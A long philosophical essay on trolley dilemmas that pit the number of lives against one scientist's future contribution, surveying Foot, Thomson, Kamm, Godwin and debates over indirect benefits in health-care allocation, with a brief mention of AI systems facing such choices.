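# Trolley dilemmas in which an AI weighs the number of lives against what one person may go on to contribute

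## The trolley problem and the scientist on the track

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone steers it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers use such cases to work out when saving more lives can justify causing a death. To isolate that question, they leave out nearly everything about the people on the tracks. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, the philosopher Frances Kamm (2013) stipulates that the one person is "equal in all morally relevant respects" to each of the five.

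The scientist case drops that stipulation. Several strangers stand on one track, and a scientist close to a life-saving discovery stands on the other. Saving the strangers saves more people today, but saving the scientist may save more in the end, if the discovery comes and nobody else would have made it. Whoever decides must judge whether the number of lives should count, and whether the good a person would go on to do should too. The choice may also fall to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or to the people who write its rules, which raises the question of whether the system should follow the same standard as a person.

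### Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander

The English philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) to test the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic ethics. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a goal or as a means to one.

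She compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. In the second, rioters threaten to kill five hostages unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both the driver and the judge can save five people by causing one death. Yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

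Double effect offers an explanation. The judge needs the innocent man to die, but the driver's plan would work just as well if the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived. Foot came to think that a different distinction explained the cases better. People have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to aid them, and the negative duty is usually stricter. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, can aid five people only by injuring a sixth.

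To distinguish the two explanations, Foot added a hospital case. Doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. The doctors neither intend that patient's death nor need it to save the five, so double effect gives no clear reason to object. Making the gas still seems wrong, and the duty not to injure explains why.

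Eighteen years later the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this answer by changing who decides. In her bystander case the driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. He can throw it and kill one person, or leave it alone and let five die without injuring anyone himself. By the reasoning used to condemn the judge, he should leave it alone. Thomson thought it permissible to throw the switch, and concluded that killing one person is not always worse than letting five die.

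Thomson then had to explain why the bystander may act, and the footbridge case tests her explanation. In this case, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man off a bridge and into its path. Everyone she asked said this would be wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five. Thomson proposed that the bystander may turn the trolley because he redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and the means he uses do not themselves violate anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning the trolley would wrong nobody if it somehow missed the man on the side track.

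Philosophers do not all agree that the bystander at the switch may turn the trolley. In 1985 Thomson claimed that he may, though not that he must, and she thought that people who felt uneasy about turning it were right to feel so. In 2008, as Kamm recounts, she decided that he may not turn it. She argued in part that a bystander who could send the trolley towards himself would have no duty to do so, and that he may not impose on someone else a sacrifice that he could make himself but will not. Kamm resists this conclusion and defends a position close to Thomson's earlier one.

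### Diversion cases and rescue cases

The driver and the bystander both face a diversion case, in which saving some people means redirecting a threat onto someone who was safe. In a rescue case, everyone is already in danger and whoever is deciding can save only some of them.

Foot's own example of a rescue involves a drug in short supply. One patient needs the whole stock to survive, but then five more arrive who each need only a fifth of it. She thought the doctor should treat the five, and described the choice as weighing "aid against aid". The same choice can arise on a railway line, where Kamm thinks it right for an impartial bystander who cannot help everyone to pull five people off the track and leave a sixth to be hit.

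The two kinds of case differ in what the decider does to the person who dies. The doctor who treats the five does not injure the sixth patient, who dies of the illness he already had, but the bystander who throws the switch kills a man who would otherwise have lived. So a person can hold that rescuers should always save the larger group and still refuse to throw the switch, because killing someone takes more justification than failing to rescue someone. Foot made this point by comparing the scarce drug with a case in which doctors could save several patients by killing a healthy man and making a serum from his body.

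The inference also fails in the other direction. Elizabeth Anscombe, replying to Foot in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*, saw nothing wrong with giving the whole drug to the single patient. She reasoned that none of the five could complain that the doctor owed it to them, and that it had not gone to waste. Someone who agrees with her about the drug can still think that a driver who is going to kill somebody should kill as few people as possible. Thomson made the same distinction in a footnote, observing that John Taurek had questioned whether a rescuer ought to prefer five people to one but was not discussing whether anyone may harm one person to spare five.

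All of this also applies when the choice takes future contributions into account. A doctor with one dose left might give it to a surgeon because of the patients the surgeon would later treat, yet be horrified at the thought of killing a stranger to keep the surgeon alive.

### Three versions of the scientist case

Because of this difference, the question "the scientist or the strangers?" has at least three versions, and a decider can reasonably answer them differently. Each version involves five strangers.

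In the rescue version, the trolley will hit all six people unless the decider acts. The scientist is at one end of the track and the five strangers are at the other, and the decider has time to pull either her or the strangers to safety, but not both. Neither choice involves killing. If the decider saves the scientist, the most likely reason is her work, although a decider who gives no weight to numbers might have tossed a coin.

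In another version, the scientist is alone on the side track and the trolley is heading for the five strangers. Turning it saves them and kills her. This is Thomson's bystander case with a victim whose future contributions might make her life more valuable. Because doing nothing saves the scientist, a decider who leaves the switch alone has not shown that he values her more. He may have judged that her research is worth more than five lives, but he may equally have thought it wrong to kill anybody, or he may have frozen. Turning the trolley is stronger evidence of his priorities, since he has then put the strangers' lives ahead of both her research and any objection to killing.

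Language models, the AI systems that generate text, are also often asked the question this way. For instance, *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) puts two people on the main track and a scientist "one step away from creating a cure for cancer" on the side track.

One remedy is to run the case again with an ordinary person in the scientist's place. If the decider still refuses to turn the trolley, her research isn't needed to explain the refusal in the original case. Another is to swap the tracks, so that the trolley is heading for the scientist and turning it saves her but kills five strangers. A decider who saves the scientist in both arrangements is probably responding to her work. One who leaves the switch alone in both is more likely to be responding to the difference between acting and standing by.

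Turning the trolley onto the strangers is the hardest of these choices to defend. Thomson permits making a threat fall on fewer people instead of more, and by head count this choice does the opposite. A defender could count the scientist's future patients too, which would make the strangers the smaller group, but the threat to those patients is a disease, not the trolley. Killing five people with a trolley so that others will escape a disease looks more like the hospital gas case than the bystander's choice, because the doctors in that case would protect some patients from one danger by exposing another patient to a new one. Thomson did not discuss scientists, so this argument extends her account, though fairly directly.

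Kamm reaches a similar verdict about people of equal standing. She thinks an impartial bystander should not even hand one person a shield if the trolley would glance off it towards five others who were not in danger. In another of her cases, one person stands in front of five, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. A bystander can move him but not the five. Kamm thinks the bystander should move him, even though the five will then die, because his usefulness as a barrier is no reason to leave him there. The bystander would save one person over five without thinking he is worth more than they are, so we should be careful about inferring people's values from their choices.

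Act consequentialists hold that the right act is always the one with the best results, so for them most of these distinctions make no moral difference. On this view, if the same people live and die and the same discoveries follow, the right choice is the same in all three versions. Much of the disagreement about the scientist case is over whether that is true.

### What can vary, and the terms for it

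The number of lives is the easiest part of the dilemma to change. Choosing between two strangers and one scientist is a different question from choosing between a thousand strangers and the scientist, at least for anyone who thinks numbers matter.

The scientist's future contribution is harder to weigh than the number of lives. It is the good she would do for others if she lived, as distinct from the value of her life to herself. Because that good may never come about, people usually weigh it by its expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If she has a 1 in 10 chance of a discovery that would save 1,000 lives, and otherwise saves nobody, her expected contribution is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 lives.

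These lives are an indirect benefit, one that third parties get because someone else was saved or treated. A direct benefit goes to the person saved or treated. When a doctor cures a surgeon of pneumonia, the surgeon's recovery is the direct benefit, and her patients benefit indirectly from the operations she later performs.

Replaceability is how much of a person's contribution others would make, perhaps later, if that person died. If a rival laboratory would find the same cure a year after the scientist, her survival only brings the cure forward by a year. If the 1,000 lives are spread evenly over ten years, having the cure a year earlier saves 100 of them. With a 1 in 10 chance of success, her expected contribution falls from 100 lives to 10.

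The simplest count gives every life the same weight and gives indirect benefits as much weight as direct ones. Saving her is then worth 11 lives (her own and the 10 she can expect to save), against 5 for saving the strangers. If her chance of success is really 1 in 100, saving her is worth only 2 lives, and the count favors saving the strangers. The answer therefore depends on a probability that a person at a switch could hardly know, and both assumptions behind the count are disputed.

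The sum also counts the strangers' future contributions as zero, which nobody has any reason to believe. The decider lacks information about them, and one of them may be a nurse or another scientist. Thomson noticed a related risk in the plain trolley case, where, for all the bystander knows, the five "workmen" are gangsters in disguise who tied the one real workman to the other track. A decider who has a detailed description of one person and only a head count for the rest can easily mistake his own lack of information for a difference between the people.

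It can matter who decides. A trolley driver is responsible for the safety of the people his trolley might hit, and if he does nothing he runs over the five, so "I did nothing" is a weaker defence for him than for a passer-by at a switch. Kamm also points out that a bystander may be the one person's friend or bodyguard, and may then be permitted to favour her when a neutral party would not be. A hospital, a government and an AI system each have some other relation to the people whose lives are at stake, and none of them is obviously a passer-by.

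Finally, the decider may choose on the spot or follow a rule that someone set in advance. The bystander has a few seconds to decide, while someone writing a hospital's rules for scarce ventilators, or a machine's instructions, chooses without knowing who will be in each group. A bystander who misjudges one scientist's prospects makes a deadly mistake once, but a rule that overrates scientists in general repeats the error each time someone applies it.

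## The case for saving whoever will do the most good

An act consequentialist would save the scientist whenever her survival seems likely to do more good than the strangers' would. The English philosopher William Godwin defended this answer more than two centuries ago with a case in which one of the people in danger is about to produce something of great value to others.

### Godwin's fire

Godwin (1756–1836), a former minister, founded philosophical anarchism. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) he imagined a fire from which a rescuer can save only one of two people. One is François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write *Télémaque*, a satire on the rule of Louis XIV that Godwin believed had made thousands of its readers better people. The other is a chambermaid who, in the first edition, is the rescuer's mother, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's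 *William Godwin* (2000) recounts. Later editions replaced her with a valet who is the rescuer's father. In every edition Godwin held that the rescuer should save Fénelon.

His argument has four premises:

1. People ought to do as much good as they can.
2. A benefit counts for the same amount whoever receives it, and whatever that person's relation to the rescuer.
3. The good that a rescue does includes whatever the survivor goes on to do for others.
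4. Saving Fénelon would do more good than saving the servant, because his book will improve its readers, who will then improve other people.

It follows that the rescuer should save Fénelon. Nothing in the premises depends on who the rescuer is, and Godwin accepted that even the valet should choose to die so that Fénelon could live.

Most objections are to the second premise. Godwin asked what magic there was in the word "my" that could overturn an impartial judgment, and added that a father might be a fool or a liar. That makes the sacrifice sound easier than it is. The political theorist Robert Lamb points out in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality* that the argument applies just as much to a kind and decent parent.

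Godwin also considered the objection that a child owes a debt to a father. In the chapter reprinted in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *William Godwin*, he replied that a benefactor earns respect for his good intentions, which have the same merit whether he helped the rescuer or somebody else. Another objection is that people know their relatives' virtues better than a stranger's. Godwin accepted that this could excuse a rescuer who chose wrongly, but denied that it could make the choice right.

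Godwin also preferred Fénelon because he thought the archbishop was a being of more worth than his valet, much as a man is of more worth than a beast. Lamb argues that Godwin never settled whether his case rested on the general good or on moral worth. If Fénelon had been a cruel man who would still have written the book, the general good would favour saving him but his moral worth might not. The case for saving the scientist can rest on the general good alone, because her patients will benefit from the cure whatever her character. Without the claim about worth, the view is easier to defend because it no longer implies that her life matters more in itself than a stranger's.

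### What Godwin conceded to his critics

In April 1800 the clergyman Samuel Parr preached a sermon in London against "universal philanthropy", aimed largely at Godwin's early dismissal of gratitude and family feeling. Parr warned that people could use concern for all mankind to hide their lack of care for anyone near them.

By then Godwin agreed with part of the criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a note of 1800 in which he listed three errors in his book, including its "unqualified condemnation of the private affections". In his reply to Parr the next year, *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, he separated the motive of an action from the criterion for judging it right. He thought parents should look after their children out of love, without needing to think about the general good. But whether the action is right still depended, in his view,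 on its effects, and love for a parent or child must give way to an important public good.

Godwin then reconsidered the rescuer who saves his father instead of Fénelon. He wrote that few people would blame this man severely, because the feeling that moved him also produces many good actions. He also thought a rescuer might have to weigh the good of saving Fénelon against the harm of breaking a valuable habit, but he did not say which was greater. If the habit matters enough, saving the father could be the right choice by Godwin's own criterion.

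Some writers have read these concessions as a retraction. Lamb disagrees, noting that the central argument stayed the same through all three editions and that the reply to Parr still puts limits on family affection. Lamb seems right, since Godwin gave up a claim about what should motivate people but kept the test of whether they had acted well.

Godwin did regret his choice of example. He thought the benefits of a book were too remote to stir anyone's imagination, and that he should have used a statesman such as Bonaparte, on the assumption that only Bonaparte's survival could prevent both despotism and anarchy. In the same pamphlet he predicted that France's government would be popular and its people free, but Bonaparte made himself emperor three years later. The mistake does not refute the four premises, but a rescuer as confident as Godwin could have let someone die for benefits that never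 came about.

### From the surgeon's patients to the scientist's

Singer, Cannold and Kuhse conclude in *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics* (1995) that the modern debate about impartiality adds little to Godwin's own debate with his critics. Writers on scarce medical resources have made more progress with his third premise, partly because their cases do not involve the rescuer's mother.

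*Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (du Toit and Millum, 2016) presents the surgeon case. Two patients have a fatal illness, and there is only one dose of serum. They are alike in every relevant way except that one is a surgeon who will save five other patients if he lives. Treating him therefore saves six people instead of one. The question is whether the five should count for less because they are indirect beneficiaries, helped through the surgeon.

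To answer it, du Toit and Millum compare two further choices. In one, a doctor can save either a man with no dependants or a mother whose sick child will die without her care. In the other, the man needs a whole dose of a drug, but the mother and child could each survive on half. The man loses out to two people in both cases, and any complaint he has seems to be the same in each. It is hard to see why his complaint should be stronger when the mother's care saves the child than when the drug does. A doctor who ignores the child in the first case also ignores somebody with as much at stake as the man.

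This is a good argument against treating indirect benefits as a lesser kind of benefit, but it does not show that two people should come before one. Anscombe, who saw nothing wrong with giving a whole drug supply to one patient instead of five, could accept the comparison and still hold that the man's claim is undefeated in both cases.

But anyone who counts the surgeon's five patients will find it difficult to leave out the scientist's future patients. Those patients may not be ill yet, but the same may be true of the people the surgeon will save next year. The scientist's patients may also have a different disease from the one that threatens her. Du Toit and Millum consider that difference in the case of a parent who needs a cure for cystic fibrosis and whose child depends on the parent to survive. The parent's claim seems to be the same whether the child has cystic fibrosis or some other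 fatal illness. And a patient gains as much from being kept alive by a new drug as by an operation.

The scientist is much less certain to succeed than the surgeon, but operations fail too, and a low chance of saving someone is a reason to give that benefit less weight but not to ignore it. The same is true of the chance that someone else would have done the work, since another surgeon might have operated on the five anyway. Someone who counts the surgeon's patients must therefore also count the people the scientist might save, but doesn't have to conclude that she should be saved, because the strangers may still have the stronger claim after both discounts.

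Du Toit and Millum leave open whether health care should ignore economic benefits, or benefits too small to matter much to anyone. The scientist's future work would still count if both were ignored, because it could save patients' lives.

### Urgent interests and health policy

A defender of this view could ask whose interests are most urgent instead of adding up benefits. This approach borrows from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that moral principles must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. It implies that a health service should sometimes accept worse results for its patients to serve more urgent interests elsewhere. For example, treating a parent so that her children can eat might come before curing somebody else's mild headaches, even though the medicine does not treat hunger.

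Unlike Godwin's sum, a view that considers urgency need not let a small rise in income for a million people outweigh one person's life, however large the total benefit. The scientist's patients still count, because their interest in surviving is as urgent as the strangers'. But equal urgency does not settle whom to save, so the choice still depends on whether numbers count and how to treat benefits that may never arrive.

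Persad and du Toit, in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, apply this argument to governments and aid programmes. One of their examples is an antibiotic for a new mother with an infection. It cures her, makes her baby less likely to catch the infection, and protects her income, which may later help pay for the child's schooling. They find a decisive case against ignoring non-health and indirect benefits like these, and a compelling one against giving them less weight than direct health benefits.

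Their numerical example shows how this could change a decision. Suppose that spraying pesticide costs $10,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health, or the equivalent) saved. Combining spraying with environmental improvements costs $12,000 per year saved, but also produces $4,000 of other benefits, such as better harvests. The combined programme looks more expensive to a ministry that counts only health, but subtracting the other benefits brings its net cost down to $8,000.

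Persad and du Toit think officials who set health budgets should consider how treating one person affects others, because these officials don't owe any particular patient the special loyalty that a doctor may. They also doubt that this approach would always favour the rich. Many chief executives are productive but easy to replace, and an extra $1,000 may do far more for a poor worker than for a wealthy one. Poor people can also benefit when someone else is treated. Whether poor people gain overall depends on the policy, so Persad and du Toit want governments to collect better data on indirect effects.

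This is a strong case for judging health programmes by all their effects, but a weaker one for ranking individual patients. Unlike someone choosing to save Fénelon for what he will contribute, an official can fund antibiotics for every new mother without deciding which of them will contribute most.

### Ripple effects and rich countries

Godwin counted the people whom Fénelon's readers would improve. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead followed such effects much further. He started from the premise that humanity could have a very long future, with vastly more people than are alive now. If so, the long-run consequences of saving a life, which he called ripple effects, could matter more than the immediate benefit. Because rich countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers, he tentatively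 concluded that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

The passage became notorious. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had come to reject longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority), quoted it in 2021 as evidence that longtermism would favour the rich over the global poor.

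The qualification "other things being equal" matters in practice, because saving a life usually costs much less in a poor country, and a donor who accepted Beckstead's premises might still give there. But the moral objection is to the comparison itself, and the qualification does not answer it. A defender of the scientist could reply that detailed evidence about one person's research is a better basis for a choice than a national average. Average productivity is also a poor guide to what one more survivor would add, or to who would have done the work otherwise. These replies concern the quality of the evidence, however, and someone who accepts Godwin's premises and comes to believe Beckstead's factual claims has no principled reason left to reject Beckstead's conclusion.

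### From choosing whom to rescue to choosing whom to kill

Every patient in the surgeon case is already ill. A doctor who treats the surgeon lets the other patient die of a disease, and du Toit and Millum's argument does not justify infecting a healthy person for the surgeon's sake. Their argument is about which benefits count, and it is compatible with Foot's stricter duty not to injure people. Someone who accepts both may pull the scientist off the track rather than the strangers, but may not turn a trolley onto the strangers to save her.

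Godwin's premises include no such limit. If people ought to do as much good as they can, and killing a less productive person would do the most good, they ought to kill him. Godwin came close to saying so in his reply to Parr, where he wrote that Lucius Junius Brutus, a founder of the Roman republic, "probably did well" to put his own sons to death to preserve the republic. The sons had conspired against the state, so their case differs from that of strangers on a track. But Godwin also wrote that sacrificing "any life" would be fitting if it preserved a man who alone could save his contemporaries from slavery.

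A person can treat future contributions as a reason for choosing whom to rescue without accepting act consequentialism. That stronger view treats contributions as a reason for any action that secures them, including turning the trolley onto five strangers.

### Fear, abuse and the choice of rules

Consequentialists can reply that killing people for not being useful would have terrible consequences beyond the deaths. Patients would fear their doctors, and officials could declare their friends indispensable. An act consequentialist includes these effects when judging each choice. A rule consequentialist judges the act by the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them. Godwin's remark about weighing one rescue against a valuable habit is an early step toward rule consequentialism.

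Rule consequentialists can accept some priorities based on contributions. Du Toit and Millum describe an American pandemic plan from 2005 that put vaccine makers and health workers first in line for an influenza vaccine. Officials can check who does these jobs, and the benefit to other patients comes soon. In the 1960s, a dialysis committee in Seattle tried to save the most valuable citizens. A rule requiring hospitals to do the same would leave far more room for prejudice.

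Trust can also change which rule is best. People might object if they agreed to donate organs on the understanding that only medical need and benefit to the recipient would count, and a hospital then began to favour surgeons. Du Toit and Millum think governments could deal with this by announcing the change before people agree to donate, but accept that a fall in donations might be a reason to rethink the policy. A consequentialist could give both responses, since they depend on how the policy would affect the supply of organs.

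Godwin's own answer to the charge of abuse is weaker. He told Parr that bad people can misuse any principle, but that his was unlikely to become popular enough to be much use to them. That reassurance would no longer hold once a hospital or government adopted the principle, though Godwin would have opposed giving them the power to apply it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought each person must judge for themselves how to promote the general good, without authority over anyone else's judgment.

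None of these replies gives a reason to spare the less productive person when nobody will ever find out. If a bystander could secretly turn the trolley onto the strangers, and was right about the scientist's cure, doing so would not frighten the public or damage trust. An act consequentialist must then say he should turn it. A rule consequentialist can still say he should not, but has to explain why he should follow a rule chosen for its good results when breaking it would do more good.

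## The case for leaving contributions out

Critics of ranking people by what they will contribute hold that being useful to others does not give someone a stronger claim to be saved. Kamm defends this view in an interview with Voorhoeve, *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*. She discusses a doctor and a janitor who both need an organ transplant, and says the doctor should not have priority, even though the doctor would go on to save five other people. In her article *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, she suggests that a doctor and a janitor who need the same medicine should perhaps have equal chances of getting it, even if the doctor would go on to save someone else's life.

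The philosopher Dan Brock presents a milder version of the view in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (2003). He borrows John Broome's idea that a claim is a duty others owe to the person herself. The patients a surgeon will save may give a hospital excellent reasons to treat her, but they do not strengthen her own claim to treatment. If she and a retired clerk need the treatment equally, their claims are equal, and fairness requires giving each of them a chance. Brock accepts that enough benefit to others could justify choosing the surgeon anyway, though the choice would still be unfair to the clerk.

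Du Toit and Millum examine four arguments against counting indirect benefits. These appeal to fairness, Kant's rule about means and ends, the function of medical resources, and what organ donors expect. They conclude that none gives a reason to treat a benefit differently just because it is indirect.

### Fairness to people who are already worse off

Suppose a hospital must choose between treating employed and unemployed patients who have the same illness and the same prospects. Treating the employed patients would also help the economy, so counting indirect benefits favours them. The unemployed patients would then miss out on treatment because they lack jobs, which already makes them worse off.

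Du Toit and Millum reply that this depends on who the patients are. The surgeon's rival for the serum might be a poor labourer or a millionaire on holiday, and treating the surgeon instead of the millionaire would not further disadvantage someone already badly off. Ignoring indirect benefits can also make inequality worse. After a road accident, an office worker and a poorer manual labourer may get the same health benefit from rehabilitation, but the labourer will miss more work if he remains disabled, so counting lost work would favour him.

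These examples show that counting indirect benefits need not be unfair to the worse off, but not that a hospital could rank its patients fairly. A committee that looked at education and earnings would usually favour people who had enjoyed better opportunities, regardless of how it ranked the occasional millionaire. Brock also warns that people tend to undervalue work in the home, which women mostly do, compared with paid work. The objection is therefore serious for many schemes that a hospital might actually adopt.

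Concern for the worse off is a weaker objection to saving the scientist. She may well be better off than the strangers, but the decider knows almost nothing about them. If she is working on malaria, for example, most of the people she would save are probably poorer than anyone on the track, so the same concern could be a reason to save her.

### Kamm's argument about mere means

Kant held that people should never treat one another merely as means. Kamm argues that the hospital treats the janitor this way when it considers whether he could be useful, finds that he could not, and refuses him the organ for that reason, even though nobody puts him to any use. The hospital would be saving the doctor partly for his usefulness, but he has nothing to complain about, because he needs the organ and is glad to get it.

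Du Toit and Millum compare this with the clearer case of a sweatshop owner who gives his workers a break only because they make more clothes after a rest. He would cancel the breaks if they stopped being profitable, because the workers' welfare plays no part in his decision. By contrast, a hospital that counts indirect benefits gives the janitor's survival the same weight as the doctor's, and would treat the janitor if nobody else needed the organ. Chappell replies similarly in the blog post *direct vs indirect beneficiaries* (2012) that the doctor and the janitor have equal value as ends in themselves, but the doctor also has value as a means of helping his patients, who are ends in themselves too.

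Kamm could answer that the janitor still loses because he is not useful, however much weight his survival received. That is true, but a man also loses when a doctor uses the last of a drug to save two others instead of him, and Kamm does not think the doctor treats him merely as a means.

Another of Kamm's cases creates a further problem. She imagines having several organs to distribute. Two patients on her side of a river, A and B, need the same organ. Five patients on the far side need the other organs, but she is too weak to cross. Once treated, B would be strong enough to take those organs across, but A would not. Kamm thinks it is permissible to treat B, even though she would be refusing A an organ because he could not serve her goal. She told Voorhoeve that this violates the rule against treating people merely as means.

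If she is right about the river, it is sometimes permissible to violate the rule, in her sense of violating it, so the rule alone cannot explain why the janitor should have an equal chance. Kamm drew much the same lesson and concluded that what matters is how a person's usefulness is connected to the thing being distributed.

### Separate spheres

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods call for different principles of distribution. Courts should punish people for breaking the law, not for being unpleasant. Every adult citizen should have a vote, including those who know little about politics. By the same reasoning, hospitals should distribute care according to medical need. A patient's value to the economy belongs to another sphere and should not affect who gets treated.

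Brock illustrates the idea with a medicine that could cure either of two patients. It would also somehow produce great wisdom in one of them. Someone who believes in separate spheres would ignore the wisdom, because the purpose of medicine is health.

Persad and du Toit present Brock as using Walzer's theory to defend a special priority for health benefits, but Brock has doubts about it himself. He thinks a health system has whatever purposes its members share. When Germany began to build a universal system in the nineteenth century, one aim was to strengthen the state by making its workers healthier, and Brock does not think the Germans misunderstood medicine. Anyone who thinks a health system should pursue only health therefore needs a separate moral argument. Persad and du Toit add that health could be unlike every other good without being more important, just as each reader of their chapter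 is unique but should not be put ahead of everyone else for that reason.

Even if the theory is right, it does not exclude the scientist's work. A hospital that accepted the theory would ignore the good Fénelon's book might do, or the jobs an entrepreneur might create. But the scientist's discovery would save people from disease, which is what medicine is for. To leave those people out, a critic must object to indirect benefits, not just to benefits outside health.

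### What makes a benefit indirect

That objection depends on a clear line between direct and indirect benefits. Brock bases the line on an activity's purpose. The purpose of giving a patient a serum is to cure that patient, so the cure is a direct benefit and any further benefit is indirect. Kamm's first account is similar, but uses the outcome the resource was designed to produce. Du Toit and Millum call these *functional* conceptions, because both depend on what an activity or a thing is for.

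One objection is that classifying a benefit as direct or indirect is arbitrary. The surgeon's five patients benefit indirectly if the purpose of giving him the serum is to cure his disease, but directly if the purpose is to save lives. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the patients have the same amount at stake under each.

Kamm's appeal to design doesn't work for kidneys, which nobody designed. Du Toit and Millum therefore consider the philosopher Larry Wright's account, on which a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it exists. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. This account works well enough for a kidney, whose function is to keep its owner healthy by removing waste. But a company might have developed a cancer drug to shrink tumours, to prolong lives or to make money. Whether a benefit counted as direct would then depend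 on the history of the company's decisions, and it is hard to see why that should affect anyone's claim to be saved.

Persad and du Toit give the example of thalidomide. Its makers sold it as a sedative, and researchers later found that it could treat cancer. An account that ties a drug to its original purpose seems to count against giving thalidomide to cancer patients. A defender could say that the drug's purpose was always to improve health. But choosing a broader description whenever the narrow one gives the wrong answer is what made the functional conceptions arbitrary.

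Kamm's second account, which Du Toit and Millum call the *recipient* conception, avoids this problem because it depends only on who needs and receives the resource. On this account, the benefit to the surgeon's patients is clearly indirect, because the surgeon gets the serum and they do not.

But a clear distinction may be morally unimportant. In a comment on Chappell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord replaced the doctor with a machine that uses the medicine to save the same patients. The choice then looks like an ordinary one between saving one person and saving several. An administrator might send the medicine to the machine, and then learn that the hospital has no machine and relies on a doctor who needs the medicine himself. Cancelling the order would be very odd, since sending the medicine will now save the doctor as well.

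Ord recognised that Kamm could accept that the two cases differ. She would then have to explain why patients lose part of their claim when help reaches them through a person. The recipient conception identifies those patients but does not explain why their claim is weaker.

### The equal worth of persons

Brock also argues that favouring useful patients conflicts with the equal moral worth of all persons. If two people needed treatment equally, the hospital would treat one person's need as more important because of that person's value to others. He compares this with the "human capital" approach, which values lives by their economic contribution and is rejected by many people in health policy.

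Du Toit and Millum think two other features explain why favoring useful patients seems wrong when those patients are merely employed. The extra benefit is economic, and it is spread so thinly across society that nobody gains anything close to what the untreated patient loses. Neither is true when a patient has a sick child who will die without her care, and people's equal worth then seems to require counting the child.

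Brock's own treatment of the surgeon supports the same conclusion. He says that the surgeon, the patient she would save and the other person who needs the medicine all have equal claims. He thinks fairness requires giving the two sides chances in proportion to their numbers, so a surgeon who would save one patient should have two chances in three of getting the medicine. But this gives her patient as much weight as anyone else. Brock is objecting to the automatic choice of the larger group, and he would object in the same way if the surgeon and her patient both needed the medicine themselves. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that equal worth is a reason to leave indirect benefits out.

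The principle that all people have equal worth rules out Godwin's claim that Fénelon was worth more than his valet, but one can argue for saving the scientist without that claim. Officials still have a reason to be careful about what they tell people. A patient who learns that he will die because his work matters less than a surgeon's is likely to take that as a judgment of his own worth, even if the hospital didn't intend it as one.

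In *Allocation of scarce resources, disability, and parity*, Kamm (2023) has since restated the point about equality by describing moral equals as not substitutable for one another. If a doctor can save only one of two patients, and the results would be equally good, an observer might not care which of them lives, but each patient cares a great deal. Kamm thinks this is why fairness can require giving them equal chances, and it also underlies her view about small extra benefits.

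### From a sore throat to a cure

Suppose a doctor can save only one of two people, and saving the second would also let her cure a third person's sore throat. Saving the second produces slightly more good, but it seems wrong to deny the first any chance of living in order to cure a sore throat. Kamm calls this kind of extra good an "irrelevant utility".

Kamm's reasoning, developed in *Are there irrelevant utilities?* (1998), combines two perspectives in an approach she calls "Sobjectivity". From an objective perspective, the two lives balance, so the sore throat decides the matter. From the first person's perspective, he would be giving up an even chance of survival, which is far too much to lose for such a small benefit to someone else. Kamm still thinks some extra goods are large enough to count.

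To check whether a large good is small for each person who receives it, Kamm compares people in pairs. However many people have headaches, none of them stands to lose nearly as much as one person with appendicitis, so curing the headaches should not come first. The scientist's patients are different, because without a cure for their fatal disease each of them will lose as much as any of the strangers will. Their benefit is therefore too large to ignore on grounds of size. To exclude them, Kamm would have to rely on the fact that they need the rescuer's help only indirectly, and it is doubtful that this matters.

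Kamm has a better argument, based on the uncertainty of the cure. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness* she considers a government that can either treat people who are already dying of AIDS or prevent infections in a much larger group. Prevention might save more lives overall, but each person in the larger group has only a small risk of dying. She writes that, on at least one view of fairness, the people who face certain death have the stronger claims.

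The same reasoning can apply to the scientist. Suppose again that she has a 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 patients. Saving her gives each patient a 10 percent chance of living, while saving the strangers ensures that each of them lives. Each patient therefore has less to gain than each stranger, even though the expected number of patients saved is 100. Someone could put the strangers first for this reason, without claiming that indirect benefits are a lesser kind of benefit.

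The argument weakens as the scientist gets closer to success, and it no longer applies if she is certain to succeed. A government that followed it strictly might also treat ten dying people instead of running a vaccination programme that would save thousands, because each person who needed the vaccine had only a small risk of catching the disease. Most people would probably want the total number of lives saved to matter at some point, and once it does, a large enough discovery could outweigh the strangers' claims.

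### The surgeon in the same emergency

Many people who would give the doctor and the janitor equal chances would make an exception for a surgeon injured in a train crash, if treating her first would allow her to operate on the other injured passengers. Drawing lots in that case seems perverse. Giving scarce influenza vaccine to the people who make it has similar support. It is hard to find a rule that allows this kind of exception but still gives the scientist no priority.

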